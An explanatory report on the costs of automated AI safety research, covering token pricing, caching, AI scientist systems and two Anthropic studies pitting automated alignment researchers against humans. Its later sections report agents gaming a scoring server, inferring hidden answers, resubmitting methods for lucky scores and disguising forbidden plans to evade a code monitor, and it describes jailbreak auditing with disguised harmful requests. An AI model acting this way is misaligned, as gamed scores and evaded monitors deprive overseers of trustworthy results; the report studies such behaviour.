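# Inference budgets for automated AI safety research

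## What an inference budget pays for in safety research

AI safety research studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Alignment research, a large part of the field, tries to make models act as their developers intend. Much of this work is experimental: researchers train a model, test how it behaves, change something and test again. Laboratories and outside groups now hand parts of that cycle to agents, which are language models that run in a loop, call tools such as a command line or a web search, and act on the results. Inference means running a model after it has been trained. A project's inference budget is the amount of text it may run through these models, or the cost of doing so. Using agents saves researchers some time but also creates work, because somebody has to set them up and check what they produce.

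Safety groups spend these budgets on research agents, auditing agents and model-written evaluations.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as a system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. An agent that proposes, runs and revises alignment experiments is called an automated alignment researcher (AAR). In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AARs the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model can supply the labels. The agents devised training methods, ran them on small models, and shared their results and code with one another.

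An auditing agent probes another model for bad behaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used an auditing tool called Petri for this. To test for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals, the agent followed a short instruction to take a plainly harmful request and invent a new disguise for it, such as a role-play or a claim of authority. The agent sent the disguised request to the model under test, and another model then scored the worst moment of the conversation from 1 (a clear refusal) to 10 (concrete help).

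In a model-written evaluation, a language model generates the test items. Chen and colleagues would like to see a model take a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure and write a realistic test that reliably triggers it and that the tested model cannot easily recognise as a test. The benchmarks in their study average about 200 examples each, which suggests how much a model would have to write. This work overlaps with auditing, since Petri's auditing agent also invents its scenarios, but a written test set stays fixed, so researchers can run it again on the next model.

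### The itemised bill

Providers charge for all of this by the token, a unit of text, and set separate prices for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, and estimates that a typical research paper in PDF has 125,000 tokens.

The number of tokens a job takes depends partly on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory, instructions and limits. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 100 programming tasks under four harnesses. Accuracy hardly changed between harnesses, but the commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex, easily reached twice the cost of bare ones. Claude Code sends the model about 12,800 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions on every call,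 compared with 240 for the barest harness tested.

Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. Anyone checking the work needs the trajectories, but outsiders often cannot get them. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% came with public code but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Inside a project, much of the reading is done by LLM judges, language models that score or filter another model's output, and this also uses tokens. Chen and colleagues used judges to grade free-form answers, inspect the code of each proposed method before training, and search 1,601 trajectories for cheating.

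The bill for a project is the sum of five items. The examples in the right-hand column come from the study by Chen and colleagues.

| Item | What drives it | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | Number of calls, and length of the context in each | The literature survey, briefing and leaderboard that agents read before proposing a method |
| Output tokens | Reasoning, code and reports | A short paper on every method, written before training |
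| Judge tokens | Number and length of the outputs to score | Code review, graded answers, the search for cheating |
| GPU time | Experiments that train or run models on rented or owned chips | About 30 minutes on one H200 processor per method |
| Human hours | Set-up and checking | Reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark |

The proportions vary considerably by type of work. An audit of a model accessed through a provider's interface may need no GPU time of its own. A research agent that trains models needs a lot of it. For example, training models for 1,601 methods at half a GPU-hour each takes about 800 GPU-hours, before any evaluation.

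Published totals also cover different expenses. Wen and colleagues' figure of roughly $22 an hour for an AAR includes computing and model calls, while Chen and colleagues' figure of $4 includes only model calls. Neither figure includes the researchers' own time, although both teams put considerable work into building and vetting the tests.

### Why agents reread, and what caching saves

The input line surprises people who have only chatted with language models. A model keeps nothing between calls, so for an agent to know at step forty what happened in the first thirty-nine, the harness has to resend the whole history of instructions, reasoning, commands and results. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same arrangement in the company's coding agent.

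The effect compounds. Suppose a session opens with s tokens and gains d tokens at every step. After n calls the model has read

total input = n × s + d × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, the pattern that *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports for agents that work in a loop. With an opening context of 10,000 tokens and 1,000 more at each step, 100 calls read about 6 million tokens and 200 calls about 22 million. These are ordinary lengths. In two collections of real users' sessions that Park and colleagues analysed, the average session ran to 84 and 87 steps.

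Prompt caching removes most of this cost. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses its stored computation for that text and charges a reduced rate, about a tenth of the normal input price according to *Silent and Costly* (2026). The match has to be exact from the first token, so a harness that trims or edits early material to save space loses the discount on everything after the edit, at least until the user has paid to store the new version.

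An agent that makes 200 calls, rereading 50,000 tokens and writing 1,000 tokens in each, uses 10 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens. In October 2026 Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so without caching these calls cost $40 for input and $4 for output.

With caching, the harness stores the 50,000 tokens once and reads them back 199 times. Storing them for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, more than ordinary input, and adds $0.25. At a tenth of the input price, the rate for most of Anthropic's models, the reads cost $3.98 and the session $8.23. The current rate for Opus 5.5 is a twentieth, which brings the reads to $1.99 and the session to $6.24. Output, a small part of the bill without caching, is then nearly two thirds of it.

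The example understates the cost of caching in two ways. It assumes a context of constant length, but a real session keeps adding tokens, each charged at the storage rate; 1,000 new tokens per call would add about $1 in storage over 200 calls. It also assumes that the agent never pauses for long. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the five-minute copy renews without charge each time the agent uses it, but the copy will expire if the agent waits half an hour for a training run. Storing the context again on the next call then costs $0.25, where a cached read would have cost one cent. An hour-long copy would still be available after the wait, at a storage price of $8 per million tokens. Chen and colleagues limited the problem by having their agents begin each new method in a fresh session and carry forward a file of notes instead of the full history.

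Measured savings fall on both sides of the example's 86%. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found savings of 41% to 80% on long agent tasks across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports 88.6% at a company where agents sent 15.31 billion input tokens and wrote 20.2 million, with 99.3% of the input coming from the cache. Even at the discounted rate, rereading can be the largest charge, because each step late in a session, even opening one file, is billed for everything that came before. Park and colleagues found that cached reads made up as much as 73% of model costs in the longest sessions.

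Providers offer another discount for work that can wait. Anthropic halves the price of input and output tokens for requests sent in a batch, which it may process at its own pace. Batches work well for grading 10,000 answers with a judge model or generating independent test items, but poorly for running an agent, because each step depends on the result of the last.

### From the price of a token to the cost of a result

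The cost of an attempt depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 programming tasks. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. When one model repeated the same task, its most expensive run typically cost about twice its cheapest, and in extreme cases runs differed thirtyfold in tokens, so a budget based on one trial run is likely to be wrong. The models also consistently underestimated their own token use when asked to predict it beforehand.

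Spending more on an attempt also does not guarantee a good result. Accuracy in these trials rose a little from the cheapest runs to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the agent often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. The provider charges for failed attempts as well as successful ones, and attempts tended to cost more on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved.

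A safety team wants to know the cost of a result it can use. The general measure is the cost per confirmed finding, which is all spending on generation and checking divided by the number of findings that pass the check. Suppose one in four attempts succeeds, and each costs $6.24, like the session above. The model cost per success is then about $25. If a specialist must also spend half an hour checking each attempt, at an assumed $100 an hour, the total for four attempts rises to about $225. The model accounts for about a ninth of that, so halving the token price would save only about $12.

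In Chen and colleagues' study, the winning method for a given failure was the best of roughly 150 that the agents had scored. Finding it took about 75 GPU-hours of training runs, so the price of one half-hour run is a poor guide to the expense of finding the method. The winning score will also tend to overstate the true effect because it is the highest of 150 noisy measurements, as Chen and colleagues point out.

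### Outcome-gradable and fuzzy tasks

How much checking a result needs depends mainly on the type of task. Wen and colleagues call their task outcome-gradable because a program can score each result against a fixed measure. An agent can therefore get scores for a hundred methods without a person reading any of them. The measure they used, "performance gap recovered", is the strong model's improvement over its weak teacher divided by the improvement that correct labels would have produced. A score of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

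A fuzzy task has no such measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of deciding what a research paper implies, on which competent people may disagree. It treats the distinction as a spectrum and adds a separate one about supervision. People can reliably judge whether a photograph contains a bus, even though the task is fuzzy because nobody can write down the rule. The troublesome tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because a reviewer's approval is then weak evidence that the work is correct.

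Alignment research requires many judgement calls. Developers cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious damage just to see what it does, so researchers study substitutes such as honesty tests, simulated scenarios and experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how well the results apply to the real case. Work that looks mechanical can also require smaller judgements of this sort. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a sound test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, but saves it in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model being tested. The code runs and returns a score, but the score doesn't show whether the model schemes.

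Automatically scored results also need checking. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most frequent answer to a set of mathematics problems was often the right one, so they could score well without solving the research problem. But a person can check only the few best methods for such shortcuts. On a fuzzy task, every additional attempt is another document to assess, and an LLM judge can do that reading only to the extent that someone has shown it to be reliable on similar material.

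The two groups draw different lessons about where to spend the money. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and running experiments to designing measures that agents can pursue without gaming them. Once such measures exist, they think inference can do much of the remaining work. Bowkis and colleagues argue, without running an experiment, that people judge some tasks badly, including a task this design work requires, which is deciding whether a measure captures what one cares about. If they are right, the human hours needed will not fall in line with the price of tokens, and some of those hours will provide less assurance than they appear to.

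## Cost figures published by builders of AI scientist systems

An AI scientist system is a group of language-model agents that carries a research project from the first idea to a finished paper. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released one of the best-known systems, the AI Scientist, in 2024. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports a cost of about $15 a paper. Builders of later systems have published figures from about a dollar to several hundred dollars a project. Most of them designed their systems for machine learning or natural science, not AI safety. But the systems go through many of the same steps as a safety group's research agents, so the figures are a useful guide for readers who know what each one covers.

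### The steps behind the bill

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions of Sakana's system. The 2024 version starts from a template that a person supplies, a working program that trains a small model on standard data. A language model proposes variations on this program and checks each idea against a database of published papers, in up to ten rounds of searching. A coding agent then plans up to five experiments and edits the program to run them. If the program crashes, the agent reads the error message and tries again, up to four times. Each experiment may run for up to two hours.

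The model writes the paper section by section from its notes, with up to 20 more rounds of searching for work to cite. An automated reviewer then produces five separate reviews, and one more model call combines them into a decision to accept or reject. All of these steps use tokens, but only the experiments use much GPU time.

The second version, introduced in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), needs no template. It writes its own starting code and then runs a tree search, trying several versions of an experiment at once and developing some of them further. A language model usually chooses the most promising version, but the system occasionally goes back to repair a broken one. The search moves from a basic prototype through tuning to the main experiments, then to ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributed.

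The last two stages continue until the computing budget runs out, so the user partly determines the cost of a paper. Yamada and colleagues found that larger searches produced better papers, although the scores came from Sakana's own automated reviewer.

### What each figure counts

Most of Sakana's $15 went on model calls, mainly for coding and writing. *Agent Laboratory* (2025), which describes a system that reviews literature, runs experiments and writes reports, breaks down costs by phase. With GPT-4o, a project cost $2.33, of which $1.73 went on writing the report and only $0.18 on running experiments. With the more expensive o1-preview, it cost $13.10, and the report again took about three quarters of the total. These low totals are mostly the price of generating text about small experiments, and the breakdown does not list GPU time.

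GPUs can make up a large share of the cost when a builder counts them too. *NanoResearch* (2026) compares three systems at $2 per GPU-hour. AI Scientist-v2 cost $6.04 per topic, with $3.75 for model calls and $2.29 for GPUs, though this is a competitor's measurement on experiments that needed little more than an hour of GPU time. NanoResearch's own system cost $4.16 per topic in its first round, and GPUs accounted for 84% of that. Counting only model calls would have put the cost at 65 cents. The system saves skills and notes from earlier topics, and by the third round its total cost had fallen to $1.43 per topic.

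In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents tried to rebuild published AI tools for biology. The average attempt cost $10.32 in model calls and $10.74 in GPU time, so GPUs accounted for about half the total. Cost also varied by model. Attempts to rebuild one protein-design tool averaged $31.24 with Claude Opus 5 and $7.96 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

For projects with heavy computation, the cost of model calls can be almost negligible. *MatHarness* (2026) reports a materials-science project that used about 970 GPU-hours on physical simulations, which would cost around $1,900 at NanoResearch's rate. The team estimates that model calls cost between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars. This estimate is rough because the team kept no overall record of tokens and worked from the price of single calls.

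*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) also gives an estimate for token use, tens of millions, along with about 2,400 GPU-hours. It is unusual in reporting human time. A researcher spent one to two hours a day watching the agent during active phases and restarting it when it got stuck. The paper does not claim that the agent was cheaper than a person.

A price per paper normally covers only the run that produced the paper. *The Little Scientist* (2026) also includes development, and reports a total of a few hundred dollars for 229 million tokens. Less than half of those tokens, 97.9 million, were used in the search with the complete framework.

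How a group pays can change the figure even more. *Beyond the Library* (2026) used agents to translate research mathematics into proofs that a computer can check. The work cost about $1,200 in subscriptions over six months, but the same tokens would have cost $13,681 at list prices. A group repeating the work through a pay-per-token API should budget for the larger sum.

The table also includes *AI-Supervisor* (2026), which looks for gaps in a research field and takes a project through to a reviewed paper, and *AppliedScientist* (2026), which revises an existing paper over five rounds of automated review. None of the dollar figures includes researchers' pay.

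| System | Published cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Scientist* | About $15 a paper | Mostly model calls |
| *Agent Laboratory* | $2.33 to $13.10 a project | Model costs by phase, for three models |
| AI Scientist-v2, measured in *NanoResearch* | $6.04 a topic | Model calls and GPU time |
| *NanoResearch* | $4.16, falling to $1.43 a topic | Model calls and GPU time |
| *AI-Supervisor* | $8 to $16 a project | Estimate for 150 to 225 model calls |
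| *AppliedScientist* | About $65 a revised paper | Mostly model calls; each paper also takes about 9 hours on one GPU |
| *The Little Scientist* | A few hundred dollars for the project | Model calls, including development; $21 for a server |
| *ReproBAIT* | $21.06 an attempt | Model calls and GPU time, but not the machine that scored the result |
| *MatHarness* | A few dollars to a few tens of dollars | Estimated model calls; about 970 GPU-hours left unpriced |
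| *Beyond the Library* | $1,200 paid, $13,681 at list prices | Model use for seven research papers |

### Attempts that never became papers

Builders usually try more ideas than they publish. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that it took about ten ideas to get one successful improvement on each published paper the system started from. People removed some of the ideas, and others failed to beat the original method when the system tested them. The cost of each successful improvement therefore includes the money spent on all ten ideas.

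Sakana's best-known result also depended on selection. Yamada and colleagues sent three machine-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit the papers. The team acknowledges that submitting without this filtering would have cost more in total. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and one of the three papers scored above the average acceptance threshold. Sakana's researchers judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference.

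### Two outside assessments

For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the 2024 system themselves. They asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They supplied two ideas and the system added ten. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system couldn't fix, and the other seven led to papers. OpenAI charges came to $42, or $6 a paper, excluding the use of the university's own computers.

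People's time was the larger expense. An undergraduate did most of the work. Building the template took 15 hours, and suggesting ideas, reading outputs and refining results took about ten more. That is roughly 3.5 hours per paper, excluding five hours for installation. Even at $20 an hour, the 25 hours would be worth $500, about twelve times the model bill.

The papers were poor. Four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers, and the median paper cited five sources. In one experiment, the system planned to test four values of a setting but used only the first. It also failed to rerun the standard method it was comparing against, so its own method appeared to win in a way Beel and colleagues describe as impossible. They expected reputable journals and conferences to reject the papers. They still found the cost remarkable, since they estimated a student would need 20 to 40 hours to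 produce something similar. The system ran on a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current models.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a newer model, a much larger budget and a harder test. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. An agent worked on each question without access to the paper, whose findings weren't online. The paper's authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

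One of the questions is close to safety research. It was whether a model's persona (its stable pattern of behaviour) can be split into separate traits that developers control by changing the model's internal parameters. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute helped set it up, and the agent's instructions said that personas can affect how readily a model cheats during training. The other question was how to trigger an alert when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

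Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, credits for GPUs, and full access to a computer and the web. The papers' authors helped set these budgets, which they considered sufficient. The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the tabular paper 1 out of 6.

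Lack of money doesn't explain why the papers were rejected, since the persona agent spent just over a third of its model budget and the tabular agent about 40%. Each rejected paper cost somewhat more than $1,000 before GPU time. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses human reviewers later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same central faults.

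But more reasoning within each model call helped. Pilot runs with reasoning switched off produced papers so weak that the team didn't send them to the authors.

The team also repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. This agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

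This evidence comes from two questions. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The core team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Stronger models have come out since. Still, the reviewers objected to basic choices of data and reasoning, so it is hard to blame the scores on bias alone. The method also takes expert time that the $3,000 doesn't reflect, since a proper review takes days.

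### Missing bills and unequal budgets

Ding and colleagues argue in their survey that any claim that one system is better than another should include cost. An agent can raise its score by making ten times as many model calls, or by running a hundred attempts and keeping the best. If its builders don't state the budget, readers can't tell whether the improvement came from a better method or more spending. A fair comparison shows a higher score for the same budget, or the same score for a smaller one. The survey cites a study of web-browsing agents in which those with extra memory and skill modules rarely beat a plain agent given the same number of tokens. It also cites a study of four coding frameworks in which the highest energy use was about nine times the lowest, and all four solved almost nothing.

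In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked how fully well-known papers describe their own tests. They found that none of the eight papers on agent benchmarks disclosed inference cost in any form. The sample is small and consists of papers that introduce tests, not papers by builders of AI scientists. Ding and colleagues' audit did not cover cost, so it doesn't show how many builders publish cost figures.

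The builders' table therefore can't be used to rank the systems. NanoResearch's $1.43 and AppliedScientist's $65 pay for different tasks, and a more expensive system may also do more. Cost can also limit how well a builder tests a system. AppliedScientist stopped at 30 papers, which cost roughly $2,000, because 100 would have cost too much.

### From the cost of a draft to the cost of an accepted draft

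For papers, the cost per confirmed finding is the cost of generating and judging a draft, divided by the share of drafts an expert would accept.

Suppose a draft costs $15 and an expert would accept one in ten. That acceptance rate is an assumption, and Beel and colleagues' seven papers would not have reached it. If an expert spends two hours judging each draft, at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, ten drafts cost $150 to generate and $2,000 to judge. The one accepted draft therefore costs $2,150, and free tokens would reduce that by only 7%.

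An automated reviewer could screen the drafts first. Yamada and colleagues tested theirs on human-written papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. It turned down 17% of the papers the conference had accepted and let through 52% of those the conference had rejected. With these error rates, the expert would read an average of 5.5 out of ten drafts and accept 0.83 of them. Generation and reading would cost $1,252, or about $1,510 per accepted draft.

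Screening therefore saves about 30% but loses one good draft in six. The error rates might be quite different on machine-written papers. The version of the reviewer that Beel and colleagues tried was much stricter, rejecting nine of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted.

The cost of checking results can also change which model is the better buy. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) gave ten models 18 trials each in running a scientific discovery campaign, and 51 of the 180 trials passed. GPT-5.6 Luna passed five trials for $6.91 in total, or $1.38 per success. GPT-6 Astra passed 13 for $190.22, or $14.63 per success. Luna seems the better buy as long as a program does the scoring.

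If a specialist spent half an hour, worth $50, checking each attempt, each success would cost about $181 with Luna and $84 with Astra, because Luna produces more failures for the specialist to read. The two models would cost the same per success if checking cost about $6 per attempt, which is less than four minutes of the specialist's time.

### What carries over to safety research

Sakana's system writes machine-learning papers, and *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents its system as a tool for autonomous discovery. Neither was built to find dangerous behaviour in models, so their success rates can't be used as estimates for a safety project. The breakdown of their costs is more applicable. A project that only sends questions to a model and writes up the answers will have costs like Agent Laboratory's, mostly for text. A project that trains models will have costs more like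 NanoResearch's, mainly for GPU time.

The acceptance rate depends on whether the task is outcome-gradable. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents have beaten experts on several outcome-gradable tasks, among which they count the weak-to-strong work of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers. Their persona project, by contrast, was a fuzzy task. The agent worked on it for six days and its own reviewer never accepted a draft, but the project needed experts in the subject to identify which of the many faults were serious.

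## Experiments that set automated alignment researchers against people

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 gave automated alignment researchers tasks that can be graded by outcome, then compared their results with those of human researchers. Wen and colleagues published their weak-to-strong study in April, and in August Chen and colleagues published a study of ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models.

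### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to train models on tasks that people can't judge reliably. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this problem by training a strong model on the error-prone labels of a weaker one. Wen and colleagues used a weak teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong student with 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies was better.

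The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the possible improvement over the teacher that a method achieves. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could train a student model, send its predictions to a server and get back a PGR score without limit. Their best method reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours. Computing and model calls cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

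One of the agents' simple methods trained the student first on the labels the teacher was most confident about and then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. A more elaborate method reached 0.93. It searched the student's internal activity for a signal of which reply was better, and gave more weight to training examples where that signal agreed with the teacher.

The people's week of work would have cost about as much as the agents' work, but the agents scored far better. Two people working eight-hour days for seven days put in 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that comes to $16,800 before computing costs.

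However, the people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also build on the people's code and, if the people worked eight-hour days, had about seven times as many hours.

The 0.97 is probably also too high. The agents could make unlimited submissions, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Some agents deliberately exploited this by training the same method from many random starting points and keeping the luckiest result, or by using changes in the returned score to work out hidden answers. On two other datasets, of mathematics and programming answers, agents found patterns that revealed the correct label without the teacher's help. On the programming data, they also ran the code to see whether it worked.

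None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, states that the team detected and disqualified the offending entries.

The researchers then applied two of the methods found on chat data to the mathematics and programming data, adjusting only their settings. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, still double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming. It relied on the student's guesses from before training, which were much weaker for code.

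A trial on a commercial model was less successful. Wen and colleagues used one method to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production system, and its score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that their way of asking the model for its preferences was too crude.

Accounts differ on which method the production trial used. The technical report describes one that estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the main experiment. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe the trial's method as the agents' most effective. If the technical report is right, the trial provides little evidence of how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would perform in production.

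### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues gave agents a wider range of problems. These included deception, in which a model under pressure states something it otherwise treats as false; sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief; and prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is processing. For each problem, the team chose an open-weight model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve.

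A search begins with four agents that survey published methods. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then work in parallel until their scores stop improving, for up to 48 hours. Each agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, chooses a method and writes a short paper about it. A monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or training examples written by a stronger model. The agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 processor. A separate program scores the model, and the result goes on a shared leaderboard.

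The short paper explains the method, its data and the reasons it might work, with at least five references. It contains no results, because the harness fixes the text before training starts. Like preregistering a clinical trial, this prevents the agent from rewriting its explanation to suit the outcome. A second monitor checks that the paper matches the code. People can then read the papers on the leading methods without working through the code.

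Agents try to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the harness calculates how much of the gap to a perfect score the training has closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the nth root of the product of n fractions. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give 63%. A method that fails to improve on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

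Using several benchmarks appears necessary. When agents worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection, their best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, gave results for each failure:

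| Failure | Gap closed by best method | Methods tried | Human ideas | Hours to pass best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 44 | 5 | 0.0 |
| Deception | 82% | 163 | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 151 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 152 | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 170 | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 209 | None | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 162 | 1 | 3.5 |
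| Hallucination | 40% | 200 | None | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 188 | None | – |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 221 | 4 | 7.4 |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. For each failure, the researchers then picked the leading method that did best on this held-out benchmark and used it to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The larger models improved too. The chosen methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost all audits with Petri, the automated auditing tool, which the team had not used to select them.

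Some of the trained models became less capable. The harness rejected a method only if the model became clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The tests had only 200 to 300 questions each, so a method could lower a score by around 11 points without being rejected. All ten reported methods lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The earlier version claimed that the methods preserved general capability, while the current one claims that they "largely" do.

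### How often the agents cheated

After each search, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read every trajectory in pieces, including the agent's reasoning, and had Opus 4.8 review the suspicious ones in full. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4%.

In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the code monitor. Some trajectories fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard. It was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, and the team did not report it as a winner.

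The true rate may be higher, because the 2.4% figure includes only what the monitors caught. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

The second study also made cheating harder than the first did. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they couldn't work out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time. They never saw the test questions, and the held-out data was stored under a separate user account, where they couldn't read it.

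### What a search costs

The hourly figures of $22 and $4 aren't comparable, because only the first includes the cost of computing for experiments. The published quantities allow a rough estimate of the full cost of a search on one failure, assuming that an H200 rents for $3 an hour and that a person takes two minutes to check each benchmark item.

| Item | Quantity | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
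| Agents' model calls | 5 agents for 48 hours, at $4 an hour | $960 |
| Training | 150 methods, 30 minutes each | $225 |
| Evaluation | 150 methods, up to 30 minutes each | Up to $225 |
| Checking the benchmarks | 5 benchmarks, 50 items each, at $150 an hour | $1,250 |

The first three items total $1,200 to $1,400, or $5 to $6 per agent-hour. The survey, code monitors and judge models would add to this unless the $4 already covers them.

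GPU time on this scale therefore explains little of the difference between $4 and $22. Wen and colleagues don't say how much of their $18,000 they spent on computing. Their agents probably used more GPU time, because they had no half-hour limit on training. The method that reached 0.93, for example, trained 16 copies of the student and combined their answers.

Checking the benchmarks may cost about as much as the search, and more if the team rejects some of them. But the team can reuse the benchmarks for later searches.

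A shorter search would also save money. On average, scores reached about 80% of their final level after the first quarter of the methods. A team willing to accept that level could stop after roughly 12 hours and spend $300 to $350 on agents and GPUs.

With larger target models, GPUs become the main expense. Chen and colleagues ran two week-long searches, on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, to improve ten safety behaviours at once. Each search used 12 agents, with eight H100 GPUs per agent. The model calls for one search would cost about $8,000 at $4 per agent-hour, and the 16,128 GPU-hours would cost about $48,000 at the same assumed $3 an hour.

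In the search on the larger model, the winning method appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. If the team had known when to stop, it could have saved nearly half the cost. Many other submissions looked safer only because they made the model refuse more requests. The harness rejected 90 methods in this search, 84 of which had made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests.

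### How fair the comparison with people was

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. Chen's team then turned the ideas into code, trained the target model three times with each one and scored the results.

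At $150 an hour, a human idea cost up to $1,200, about as much as a full search by five agents, which produced around 150 methods. The best of these beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents would spend about $130 on model calls in that time.

The average depends partly on failures where no human idea had a valid score above zero. On social bias and reward hacking, every human idea scored zero, so the agents only needed a method that scored above zero and passed the capability check. This took them 6.7 hours on social bias, so the zeros don't mean the human ideas were unusually poor. On power seeking, the only human idea failed the capability check. On the other four failures, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best valid human idea.

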